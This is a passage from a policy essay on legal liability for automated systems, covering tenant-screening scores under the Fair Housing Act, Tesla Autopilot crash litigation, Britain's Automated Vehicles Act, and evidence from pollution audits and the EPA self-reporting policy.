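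Six days later a judge in Massachusetts reached a different result at an earlier stage of a case against the same company, by then called SafeRent. Mary Louis, a Black woman whose voucher covered about 69% of her rent, had applied for an apartment managed by Metropolitan Management Group. Metropolitan rejected her because of her SafeRent Score, which took no account of the voucher. She offered references from landlords and employers, but Metropolitan replied that it did not accept appeals and could not override the result. She eventually rented an apartment that cost $200 more a month, in an area with more crime.

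SafeRent Solutions (2022) argued that housing providers, not SafeRent, were responsible for housing decisions. *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (Kelley, 2023) let the discrimination claims proceed against both SafeRent and the landlord. The plaintiffs alleged that SafeRent alone controlled how it calculated scores, wouldn't tell landlords the method, and advertised the product as a way to "automate human judgment." If so, SafeRent effectively decided who got an apartment. Neither company's role in the decision was a reason to dismiss the claims against the other.

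Kelley had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true. Greater Boston Legal Services (2024), which represented the plaintiffs, reports that SafeRent agreed to settle in 2024. As a result, the case did not establish whether the score was discriminatory. Kelley also distinguished the Connecticut case, which involved a different product and had gone to trial. The rulings are therefore compatible, but they leave a vendor's liability uncertain.

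That uncertainty undermines HUD's main reason for the third-party defense. If the defense had become law, a landlord might have escaped liability because it bought the score, and the vendor might have escaped because it didn't make the decision. The tenant would then have had nobody to sue for discrimination under the Act, although the vendor could still have had accuracy duties under credit reporting law.

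The case also shows that landlords can delegate heavily without a shield. Metropolitan was fully exposed to a lawsuit, yet it allegedly treated the score as final. The other plaintiff, Monica Douglas, also had a voucher and a low SafeRent Score, but her prospective landlord considered an appeal and accepted her. The product therefore left room for human review, and the third-party defense would have given landlords less reason to allow it.

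### When harmless inputs add up to a proxy

The first and third defenses require someone to examine the model, which seems safer, but they focus on individual inputs. HUD described a defendant breaking a model down "piece-by-piece" to show that no factor could have caused the disparity. Commenters objected that several factors can together reveal a protected trait even when none does so alone.

Inputs that are each weak proxies for group membership can together predict it accurately. Suppose applicants are split evenly between two groups, and a model uses yes-or-no questions that 60% of one group and 40% of the other answer "yes." A guess about someone's group based on one answer would be right only 60% of the time, so few people would call that input a close proxy. If the answers are otherwise unrelated, a guess based on the majority of 11 answers would be right 75% of the time, and one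 based on 101 answers would be right about 98% of the time. Real inputs overlap, so each new one usually adds less information than in this example, but a large model can use many more of them.

A model designed only to predict missed rent can still use a combination of inputs that stands in for an applicant's race. This can happen if its training data are biased, or if race is related to missed rent for reasons the other inputs don't capture. An algorithm that keeps learning could start using such a combination after a reviewer had approved the algorithm, as commenters also warned.

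An input can also have a large disparate impact without being a proxy for a protected characteristic, and a search for proxies would miss it. The plaintiffs in the SafeRent case alleged that in October 2021 the median credit score was 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers. A court might not call credit scores a close proxy for race, because they overlap too much between groups to identify anyone's race reliably. They can also predict some kinds of risk. A model that relied on them might satisfy the first defense, even if taking vouchers into account would predict unpaid rent better and exclude fewer Black applicants.

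### The case for certainty

Many landlords, lenders and insurers told HUD that the 2013 test exposed them to expensive litigation over ordinary risk assessment. They said they would pass the costs on to renters and customers or offer less credit and insurance. HUD also said that models can help lenders extend credit to people they have underserved.

The law may also make models easier to challenge than human judgment. Under *Inclusive Communities*, a plaintiff has to identify a policy, and a one-off decision may not count as one. A scoring formula applied to every applicant is clearly a policy, but a leasing agent's separate judgments about each applicant may not be. If fear of lawsuits led landlords to replace a fairly accurate model with agents who have worse biases, discrimination could increase while becoming harder to prove. For the same reason, a shield for checked machines produced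 the best result in the earlier example of human errors that nobody sues over.

This is an argument for protecting landlords who test their models. The third defense came closest to doing that, and plaintiffs could have challenged it by showing that the reviewer was not neutral or that the review was incomplete. But commenters complained that it was unclear whether the review had to happen before anyone used the model. If it didn't, a landlord could wait for a lawsuit and then pay for a review, which would help the landlord in court but not the applicants the model had already rejected. The reviewer also didn't need experience in fair housing. Small firms would have found a review harder to afford, and its value would have depended on how independent paid auditors are.

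The proposal also may not have provided much certainty. HUD did not define a "recognized third party" or say how such a party "determines industry standards," so landlords and tenants would have had to litigate both. When HUD refused to give insurers a safe harbor in 2016, it said that defining one precisely enough to avoid case-by-case disputes was "practically impossible."

### HUD's replacement in 2020

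HUD received 45,758 comments on the proposal. In its final rule of September 2020, it dropped all three model defenses, saying that they would likely have been "unnecessarily broad in their effect" and that it was too early to address algorithms more directly.

The replacement defense depended on results instead of inputs. A defendant could win by showing that its practice was meant to predict an outcome, that it had a valid interest in predicting it, and that the predicted outcome did not have a disparate impact when the court compared similarly situated people. The defense applied no matter who had built the model, and even if there was no model. It therefore removed the special incentive to buy one, much as immunity for all decisions removes the special incentive to automate them.

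HUD gave the example of a lender whose risk assessment rejects more applicants from a protected group. If the assessment held that group to an unnecessarily strict standard, borrowers from the group should default less often than other borrowers. If they default at least as often, the lender has a defense.

But average default rates can be misleading. Suppose a model in effect accepts white applicants with up to a 10% risk of default, but Black applicants only up to 8%. If half of the approved white borrowers have a 1% risk and half have a 10% risk, 5.5% of them will default on average. If all the approved Black borrowers have an 8% risk, they will default more often, even though the model held them to a stricter standard. A court could avoid this mistake if it read "similarly situated" to mean close to the cut-off and compared only those borrowers.

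Courts never applied the new defense because a federal court in Massachusetts blocked the 2020 rule on October 25, one day before it was due to take effect. In January 2023, the Justice Department (2023) told the court in the SafeRent case that the Fair Housing Act covers tenant-screening companies. In the department's announcement, HUD's general counsel said that both landlords and screening companies had to avoid unjustified disparate impacts, though the government had proposed excusing landlords who relied on a vendor less than four years earlier. HUD reinstated its 2013 test in March 2023.

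### Withdrawing enforcement instead of granting a shield

In January 2026 HUD (2026) proposed to delete its disparate impact test and leave the subject to the courts. It argued that the test had lost much of its value because courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute. It also cited an April 2025 executive order that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible."

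HUD had not finalized the proposal by August, when it issued a further notice (HUD, 2026) that added changes to another set of civil rights rules and invited comments until October 9. In December, the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Reconstructing Opportunity* (2026) still described the deletion as a proposal.

If HUD deleted the test, a tenant like Mary Louis could still sue, and a landlord couldn't win just by naming the company that made the score. HUD does not say that disparate impact claims are invalid, as the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026) points out, and *Inclusive Communities* would still allow them. Fourteen state attorneys general said in September that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in housing and lending, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *NFHA Commends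 State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (2026).

The recent federal actions make it less likely that anyone will bring a case. HUD says that its proposal affects no rights or obligations, but a right is worth less to a tenant if the agency that used to help enforce it stops doing so. The National Fair Housing Alliance, an advocacy group, says that HUD has cut its fair housing enforcement staff in half. Even the National Apartment Association, a landlords' trade group, describes the federal actions as a significant change in enforcement priorities (*Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026).

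Like a shield, weaker enforcement can reduce checking. But it does not favor bought models over in-house ones, or software over leasing agents, as the third-party defense would have. It also protects the landlord less reliably, since private plaintiffs and states can still sue and a later administration could resume enforcement.

The August proposal would go further and remove disparate impact from HUD's rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers organizations that receive federal money. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private plaintiffs can sue under Title VI only for intentional discrimination, so only the government can enforce the disparate impact rules. If HUD deletes them, the government will lose that ability too, although the same organizations could still face disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in housing cases.

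It will be hard to tell from complaints whether weaker enforcement leads to more discrimination. Private fair housing groups and the Justice Department handled 20,805 complaints in 2025, about 13% fewer than the 24,001 in 2024, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026). But over the same period, attempts to cut the groups' federal funding forced some to close temporarily and most to reduce their services, so fewer people may have had somewhere to complain. For the first time since the annual reports began in 1996, HUD also refused to share its own figures. Tenants rejected because of a score may not know that it treats some groups worse than others, so they may never complain.

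## Driver assistance: who is liable when a supervising driver fails

A carmaker can pass much of the responsibility for its software to the driver by warning the driver to supervise it. This takes no new law, whereas landlords would have needed a new federal rule to pass responsibility for a tenant's score to the company that made it. The driver then has strong legal reasons to pay attention, but people may be unable to supervise a car that nearly always drives well.

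### Driver assistance and automated driving

The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) grades driving automation on a scale from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car can steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver must watch the road throughout and correct any mistakes. This is driver assistance, and Tesla's Autopilot is the best-known example. Levels 3 to 5 count as automated driving, which doesn't need constant supervision in at least some conditions. A Level 3 car may still need a person to take over, while a Level 4 car can stop safely on its own if nobody does.

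Tesla's manual told drivers to use Autopilot's steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, and to stay fully attentive. The car displayed a reminder to hold the wheel each time the driver turned the feature on. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) explains how such warnings can help a manufacturer in court. The manufacturer can argue that a driver who ignored them was the sole cause of a crash. Under Florida law, it has no duty to warn of a danger the driver already knows about. A driver's failure to read a warning also usually defeats a claim that the warning was inadequate, unless the manufacturer made it hard to read. So the manufacturer has some protection whether or not the driver read the manual.

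Warnings can prevent accidents, and the driver is often the person best placed to avoid a crash. But a warning costs the manufacturer very little and has the same legal value whether or not drivers obey it. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Fortune (2025) reports that many similar cases were dismissed or settled before trial.

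### The Uber crash and the moral crumple zone

In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was developing software to drive without supervision, but the software was unfinished, so the company paid a safety driver to watch the road. The driver had been streaming a television show. Uber settled with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide but did not charge Uber. In 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received probation.

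The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish had already coined the term "moral crumple zone" for what happens to people in this position. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, these people absorb the blame for a system they had little control over, which protects the system and the company behind it. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* applies the idea to the Uber crash, arguing that people lose focus when they passively monitor a reliable system, so a law that requires them to do it sets them up to fail.

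One objection is that the safety driver did have control. Federal investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash. Streaming a show is also different from a momentary lapse, and a rule that excused it would remove one reason to watch the road. But the driver's fault doesn't make Uber's own decisions any safer. The investigators also criticized the company's supervision of its drivers. Uber had stopped putting two people in each car, and it had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving.

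Htin's claim that blaming the driver "absolved" the automation's design also goes too far, at least for damages. An employer is normally liable for an employee's negligence at work, so blaming the safety driver would not have protected Uber from the family's claim. But a private owner is not the carmaker's employee, so if the owner takes all the blame, the carmaker owes nothing. The moral crumple zone therefore protects Tesla from damages better than it protected Uber.

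### The Key Largo crash

George McGee bought a Tesla Model S in 2019 to help with a 100-mile drive between Boca Raton and Key Largo, Florida. On April 25 of that year, McGee was using Autopilot on Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road a few miles from home. Autopilot limited the speed there to 45 mph, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. The car kept steering and displayed an alert that its cruise control would not brake while McGee pressed the accelerator.

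McGee then dropped a phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light where the road ended, and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Benavides died and Angulo was badly injured.

By McGee's own account, a driver watching the road would have had a clear view of the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away. At 62 mph, a car covers that distance in about 11 seconds. The car's computer had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but the car did not brake or sound a warning. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before the crash and displayed a visual alert, which McGee was unlikely to see because he was looking at the floor.

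A driver can understand who is legally responsible and still be wrong about what the system will do. McGee knew that the car was not self-driving and that the driver was responsible for stopping at signs. But McGee also thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes, and expected it to stop for a parked car.

If a driver ignored repeated warnings to hold the wheel, Autopilot locked them out for the rest of the trip. McGee received 23 of these "strikeouts" in about three months of ownership. McGee often then pulled over, put the car into park and back into drive, and turned Autopilot on again. On the final drive, McGee had already received one strikeout and was one warning away from another. Tesla's records contained this history, but the company did not suspend McGee's access for longer or require any training.

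### Evidence about the design and marketing

Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla, alleging that Autopilot was defective in where it would operate, how it monitored drivers and how it responded to obstacles. The table is based on the court's order and Tesla's post-trial motion (Tesla, 2025).

| Alleged defect | Plaintiffs' argument | Tesla's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers could use Autopilot on unsuitable roads | Cadillac already limited its system to suitable roads, and federal investigators had recommended such limits in 2017 | More than 70 models had driver assistance in 2019, and only that Cadillac, which allowed hands-free driving, had such a limit |
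| Monitoring was too weak | Autopilot did not keep drivers attentive, and they could quickly undo a lockout | Sensing hands on the wheel was standard, and only four cars used a camera facing the driver |
| The car did not brake or sound a warning | It detected the obstacles in time to prevent the crash or make it less severe | No car of the time could have stopped, and braking for objects outside the lane would have caused false alarms |

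Tesla's answer about braking is fairly strong. It said the computer had detected the Tahoe in a test mode that collected data but could not control the car. It also pointed out that McGee was pressing the accelerator. But both sides agreed that Autopilot stays on when the driver presses the pedal as lightly as McGee did.

The monitoring claim is harder to answer. Tesla argued that McGee's hands were on the wheel for the last 20 seconds before the crash. If so, the system was measuring the wrong thing, because McGee was looking at the floor for part of that time.

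The evidence that a better design would have prevented this crash is weaker. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have reached for the phone in any car, and that drivers without Autopilot also run that stop sign. They had no study showing that Autopilot makes drivers more likely to reach for things they drop. The plaintiffs' best evidence was McGee's record of strikeouts. In 2023 Tesla recalled cars to strengthen Autopilot's safeguards, and one expert testified that with this change McGee would probably have been suspended from Autopilot before the crash.

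The evidence on marketing also had gaps. In a video caption, Tesla said that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had said that Autopilot was already safer than human drivers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, later concluded that the name "Autopilot" could lead drivers to trust it too much. But there was no evidence that McGee had seen the video, and McGee did not think Musk's statements had influenced the purchase. In a German survey that Tesla commissioned, only 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself, though 7% of a large fleet is still many drivers.

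### The verdict

Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom rejected Tesla's argument that McGee's admissions settled the case. An injury can have more than one legal cause, and a jury could find that Autopilot's design had encouraged drivers to become complacent. Bloom also let the jury consider punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. According to the law firm WSHB, she reasoned that evidence about Tesla's marketing, design choices and warnings could show conscious disregard of known risks.

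In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It valued the losses of Benavides's parents at $59 million, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, and Angulo's at $70 million. Tesla owed 33% of the total, about $43 million, plus $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, and Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer.

Paying only a third of the harm gives Tesla too little reason to prevent it. McGee's share came to about $86 million, far more than most drivers could pay. Tesla did not have to cover the shortfall, though a manufacturer would under Hay and Spier's remedy.

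Punitive damages can make up for crashes in which the manufacturer pays too little or nothing. If Tesla paid $243 million in about one of every six equally harmful crashes and nothing in the others, its average payment would be close to a third of the harm from each crash. Tesla's settlements are often confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether its payments overall are too low or too high.

In February 2026 Bloom upheld the verdict, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Insurance Journal).

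### The arguments on appeal

Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending. Tesla mainly argues that McGee's recklessness was the only cause of the crash and that carmakers don't have to insure the public against reckless drivers. It also says the jury should have judged the car by the technology of 2019. The plaintiffs respond that manufacturers have to guard against foreseeable carelessness, and that Tesla's design and marketing made McGee's foreseeable.

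*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the verdict will discourage new safety features. It contends that Tesla is being punished for offering one optional technology without adding others that few competitors had. Tesla argues that any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting many careful ones. If so, holding the manufacturer liable for the reckless drivers could lead to more deaths.

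This argument is strongest for features that clearly prevent crashes, such as automatic emergency braking. Studies of real crashes have found that it roughly halves the rate at which cars hit the vehicle in front. The evidence for Level 2 systems is much weaker. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, reported little evidence that they prevent crashes beyond those that emergency braking and similar features already prevent. Tesla has published figures showing fewer crashes per mile with Autopilot, but drivers use it mostly on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile anyway. A shield for everything called "driver assistance" would therefore protect features with very different safety records.

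Tesla and its supporters also rely heavily on Tesla's compliance with industry standards. Following common practice is some evidence of care, and it gives manufacturers a standard they can know in advance. But that standard may be poor. In 2024, IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 partial automation systems, finding 11 poor and none good. If matching competitors were a complete defense, liability would give manufacturers no reason to do better.

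The punitive damages may be the most vulnerable part of the verdict. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a business-friendly legal group, points to a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages over another Autopilot crash. The court found that Tesla's system was state of the art and met all industry and regulatory standards. Tesla also says that state law limits punitive damages to three times the compensation it owes. That limit would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million. According to Electrek (2026), Tesla says the parties agreed to such a limit before the trial.

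The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have supported Tesla's appeal. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* also reports that Judge Bloom sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations involving crash data. Tesla had told the plaintiffs that some data did not exist, but an independent researcher recovered it. A manufacturer that withholds software logs gains some of the benefits of a liability shield, because victims can't use logs they never see.

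### The Florida bill and later cases

Florida Senate Bill 1616 would have limited the liability of makers of advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. It died in committee on March 13, 2026, three weeks after Bloom upheld the verdict, but senators can introduce it again.

Since the Benavides verdict, Tesla has settled some lawsuits before trial, but it has not settled all of them early. In September 2026 it settled a lawsuit over the death of Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, whose Model S hit a fire truck in California, on undisclosed terms. The lawsuit alleged that Tesla's advertising led him to believe the car would drive itself. According to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026), Tesla replied that he had ignored warnings in the manual and in the car. Before the settlement, the judge had ruled that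 the name "Autopilot" was plausibly misleading.

Other developments have favored Tesla. The Ninth Circuit broke up a class action that accused the company of misleading customers about self-driving (Law360's *Transpo Tracker*). Federal investigators found that a Tesla driver who crashed into a Texas home, killing a 76-year-old woman, had overridden Autopilot by fully pressing the accelerator (Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). Blaming the driver makes more sense in that case than in McGee's, because McGee pressed the pedal lightly enough for Autopilot to keep steering.

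These cases can't show whether liability has improved driver monitoring. Tesla's 2023 recall came before the verdict and followed an investigation by NHTSA, which had found that Autopilot did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. Even after the recall, drivers could use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for. NHTSA then opened a second investigation into whether the recall was adequate, citing 20 crashes in recalled cars.

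### How well drivers pay attention

Studies of everyday driving are a better guide to how attentive drivers usually are than crash investigations, which leave out the trips that end safely. In 2021, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compared where Tesla drivers looked just before and just after they turned Autopilot off, and found that they spent more time looking away from the road while it was on. However, people may use Autopilot on easier stretches of road, where looking away is less dangerous.

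IIHS published two month-long studies in 2024. In one, 29 volunteers drove a Volvo with a Level 2 system. They were much more likely to use a phone, eat or do something else distracting with the system on than without it. In the other, 14 people who had never used Autopilot drove a Tesla more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 warnings to pay attention. About half came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough for the car to detect.

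The Tesla drivers learned to respond to the first warning, so the car escalated to stronger ones less often as the weeks passed. But they also became more distracted between warnings. They had learned to keep the warnings from escalating instead of watching the road, which is a form of sham compliance, even if unintentional. A study of only 14 drivers can't establish how common this is, but the warnings evidently didn't train these drivers to pay steady attention.

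None of these studies varied the driver's liability. The drivers were already legally responsible for the car, and an accident could have killed them, yet their attention still slipped. Htin describes a more extreme case, the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, in which trained pilots failed to monitor their engine instruments for several minutes after an automatic throttle malfunctioned. Adding a threat of damages to the risk of death is unlikely to make people much more attentive. Liability may still have some effect, since drivers might be more distracted if they owed nothing for injuring other people.

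Drivers can more easily control decisions they make in advance, such as whether to turn the system on or put their phone out of reach. A better experiment would offer some drivers a bonus for watching the road and measure both these decisions and where they look. If the bonus improved only the decisions, making drivers liable could still reduce accidents, but manufacturers would need a separate reason to build better monitoring. The Benavides verdict gives them such a reason if it is upheld on appeal.

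### Britain's immunity for the user in charge

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the government to authorize a vehicle as self-driving only if the vehicle can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. The government must set safety principles intended to make authorized vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

While an authorized feature is driving, the person in the driver's seat becomes the "user-in-charge." If the car speeds or runs a red light, that person commits no offense. They still have the driver's duties that don't depend on how the car moves, such as insuring it and making sure children wear seat belts. They must also stay fit to drive, because the car may issue a "transition demand," a request to take over within a set time.

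When that time runs out, the immunity ends, even if the person has not taken control, but the car must still be able to deal safely with someone who doesn't respond. The Act therefore relies on the person to notice an alarm, whereas Autopilot relied on McGee to notice the danger itself. Noticing an alarm is easier, but someone who has been reading still needs time to understand the traffic around them. An international regulation for automated lane-keeping systems generally gives the person at least 10 seconds, during which a car at 60 mph travels 880 feet.

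This immunity covers criminal offenses but not compensation. Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the car's insurer pays people injured when an automated car causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. Unlike Benavides's family, who had to prove that Tesla's software was defective to win damages, these victims don't have to prove a defect before the insurer pays them.

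The Act also makes a company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, responsible for how an authorized vehicle drives. Regulators can fine the company, order it to fix problems, or withdraw the authorization. The company and its senior managers can be criminally liable for giving regulators false safety information or withholding safety information. In De Chiara and colleagues' model, shielding the operator does less harm when the developer becomes liable, and Britain's law takes roughly that approach.

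The main danger is that regulators might authorize a car that isn't safe enough. The person inside would then have permission not to watch, and nobody would catch the car's mistakes. Drivers of ordinary Level 2 cars might also wrongly believe the immunity covers them. To reduce this risk, the Act restricts marketing that could make people think an unauthorized car is self-driving. A name like "Autopilot" could be a problem under such a rule even without proof that it misled a particular driver.

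There is no evidence yet of how people will behave under the immunity. In 2025 the government said it planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

### American states that treat the system as the driver

Several US states also treat an automated system as the driver, but many of their laws are less clear about who is liable for what it does. Since 2019, Florida has counted an automated driving system as the vehicle's operator while the system is on, whether or not anyone is in the car. This rule could not have excused McGee, because Autopilot is only a driver-assistance system.

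Software can't pay a fine, so treating it as the driver can leave nobody to punish unless the law also names a person or company. A 2017 Texas law treats the owner of the automated system as the operator under traffic laws. A California law that took effect in July 2026 lets police send the manufacturer a traffic violation notice when a car is driving itself. These laws mostly concern traffic rules, and victims generally still must use ordinary negligence or product liability law to recover damages.

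Michigan goes further for some fleets of automated cars that manufacturers run themselves, requiring the manufacturer to assume liability when its system is at fault in an accident. This gives the manufacturer a reason to improve the system whether or not a passenger is paying attention. The rule also avoids the argument that dominated *Benavides*, because there is no supervising driver for the manufacturer to blame.

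Tennessee treats the system as the driver when deciding whether a car's owner is liable for an injury, but only if the owner used it reasonably and followed the manufacturer's instructions and warnings. This safe harbor gives owners a reason to use the system properly, but the manufacturer writes the instructions. If the manufacturer warns against using the system in heavy rain but doesn't prevent it, an owner who uses it then could lose the protection, and the manufacturer could blame the owner for ignoring the warning.

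## Field evidence on audits, self-reporting and compliance defenses

It is too early to know whether Tennessee's rule makes the owners of self-driving cars more careful. Lawmakers and regulators in other fields have tried similar conditions for longer. They have required audits, offered leniency to firms that report their own violations, protected firms that follow a recognized standard, and made insurance compulsory. A firm can most easily fake compliance with such a condition when it picks and pays its own checker, the checker looks only at procedures, nobody can catch a lie, or the firm bears none of the loss when something goes wrong.

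### Auditors who work for the plants they audit

The best evidence on audits comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 its more polluting plants have had to hire an outside auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happened when plants no longer chose or paid their auditors.

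Under the old system, plants could shop around for a lenient auditor despite strict formal rules. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. Plants typically paid about $480 for an audit, but doing one properly at a textile plant would have cost about $800, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

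To check the auditors' reports, the researchers had engineering colleges measure the same pollutants at the same places soon afterwards. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particles in smoke, and that 73% were at between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, the auditors overstated the share of readings within the limit by about 29 percentage points.

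### What changed when plants stopped choosing their auditors

The researchers randomly selected 233 of 473 plants for a new two-year system. They randomly assigned each one an auditor, whom they paid a flat $900 from a central fund. The colleges rechecked a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy, ranging from $700 an audit for the least accurate quarter of auditors to $1,050 for the most accurate half.

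False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, from 29 percentage points to about 5. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from using more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Part of this gap comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. The gap shrinks to 0.14 or 0.11 when the researchers cap the highest readings, though other measurements at the same plants suggest that those readings were real.

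The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because nearly all the improvement was at the dirtiest plants. These plants had the most to lose from an honest report. The regulator responded with a closure warning or a power cut in over 70% of cases when pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases when it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

More accurate audits therefore changed behavior mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. A safe harbor with a single pass mark would instead give firms just below the mark a strong reason to improve, but give firms that already passed none. Firms far below the mark might not bother, since a modest improvement would still leave them unprotected.

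The experiment tested the reforms as a package, so it can't show which part mattered most. Reported pollution under the new system jumped just as the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. But each part would probably be weak alone. With only random rechecks, plants could still reward lenient auditors with more business, and higher pay would do little if nobody checked the auditors' work. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reforms cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300.

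### Auditing an automated system

Pollution is easier to audit than most automated decisions because a second laboratory can repeat the measurement and compare it with a legal limit. A second auditor could rerun a tenant-screening model on the same applications if the developer had kept the exact version the first auditor tested. Rerunning the model would expose an auditor who invented results, but neither auditor could fully measure the model's error rate, because they couldn't know whether the rejected applicants would have paid their rent. Errors in medical systems are easier to measure, since a biopsy or a later scan often shows whether a diagnosis was right.

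Plants in Gujarat knew the dates in advance under both audit systems, so they could have run their pollution controls harder on those days. A developer who knows the test could similarly tune an automated system to it. Preparing would be harder if the auditor drew a surprise sample of decisions the system had already made.

Random assignment also requires a pool of independent auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Far fewer organizations may be able to test an advanced AI system, and some may hope to work for its developer later.

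Auditing human oversight is harder still, because a log can't show whether a reviewer was paying attention. A theoretical proposal by Rahman, cited by Duflo and colleagues, might help. In it, a monitor's employer changes the thing being monitored and sees whether the monitor reports the change. Software makes this easy. An auditor could plant 20 known errors among the recommendations a reviewer sees, and require the reviewer to catch at least 16. Someone who normally catches 90% of errors would pass about 96% of the time, someone who catches half would pass less than 1% of the time, and someone who approved everything would always fail, even with a complete log. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, and the auditor would have to remove them before they affected a patient or an applicant.

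### Leniency for firms that report themselves

A firm may avoid looking for its own violations if regulators can use the findings against it. When the Coors Brewing Company reviewed its brewery in Golden, Colorado, it discovered that spilled beer was causing illegal emissions. Coors disclosed the emissions, and the state sought more than $1 million in fines over a problem it would probably never have found.

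In 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to address this with its Audit Policy. One part of an EPA fine takes back what a firm gained by breaking the rules, and another reflects how serious the violation was. The agency agreed to waive the second part if a firm found the violation through systematic audits, reported it within 21 days without prompting, fixed it within 60 days, prevented a recurrence and cooperated. The policy excluded repeated violations and those that caused or might cause serious harm.

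Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared about 3,400 violations that firms reported under the policy between 1994 and 1999 with violations that the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the self-reported violations but only 17% of the others. The EPA highlighted 600 self-reported violations in one newsletter, and 511 of them were failures by the telephone company GTE to notify authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid.

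Three very large cases distort the count because they account for 1,493 of the violations. But with those cases excluded, the fines the EPA proposed before any reduction were also lower for self-reported violations. Missing paperwork isn't always trivial, because emergency crews may need to know where acid is stored.

Firms may have kept quiet about their worst violations, which the policy protected least, or their audits may have found a lot of missing paperwork. Either way, the number of self-reports is a poor measure of how well such a policy works. An AI safe harbor that rewarded disclosure could likewise attract hundreds of reports about late forms and very few about harmful decisions.

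### When self-policing was more than symbolic

Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that firms that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators shifted enforcement away from these firms, which seems to have been justified on average.

The average covers facilities with very different results. Toffel and Short's 2008 draft of *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* reports strong evidence of fewer abnormal toxic releases at facilities with clean records, but no such evidence at facilities with poor records.

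*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) used data on US industrial sites from 1993 to 2003 to examine which facilities kept their promises to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, or if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to do so.

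None of these facilities received leniency at random. A company that has just hired a good safety manager may both disclose more and pollute less, even if the leniency made no difference. The policy may therefore have helped identify careful firms more than it made firms careful. That is still useful to a regulator deciding where to send inspectors, but it is a weaker argument for a liability shield. The EPA's policy reduced only what firms owed the government, whereas a liability shield takes compensation away from victims, and it prevents little harm if it mostly protects firms that were already careful.

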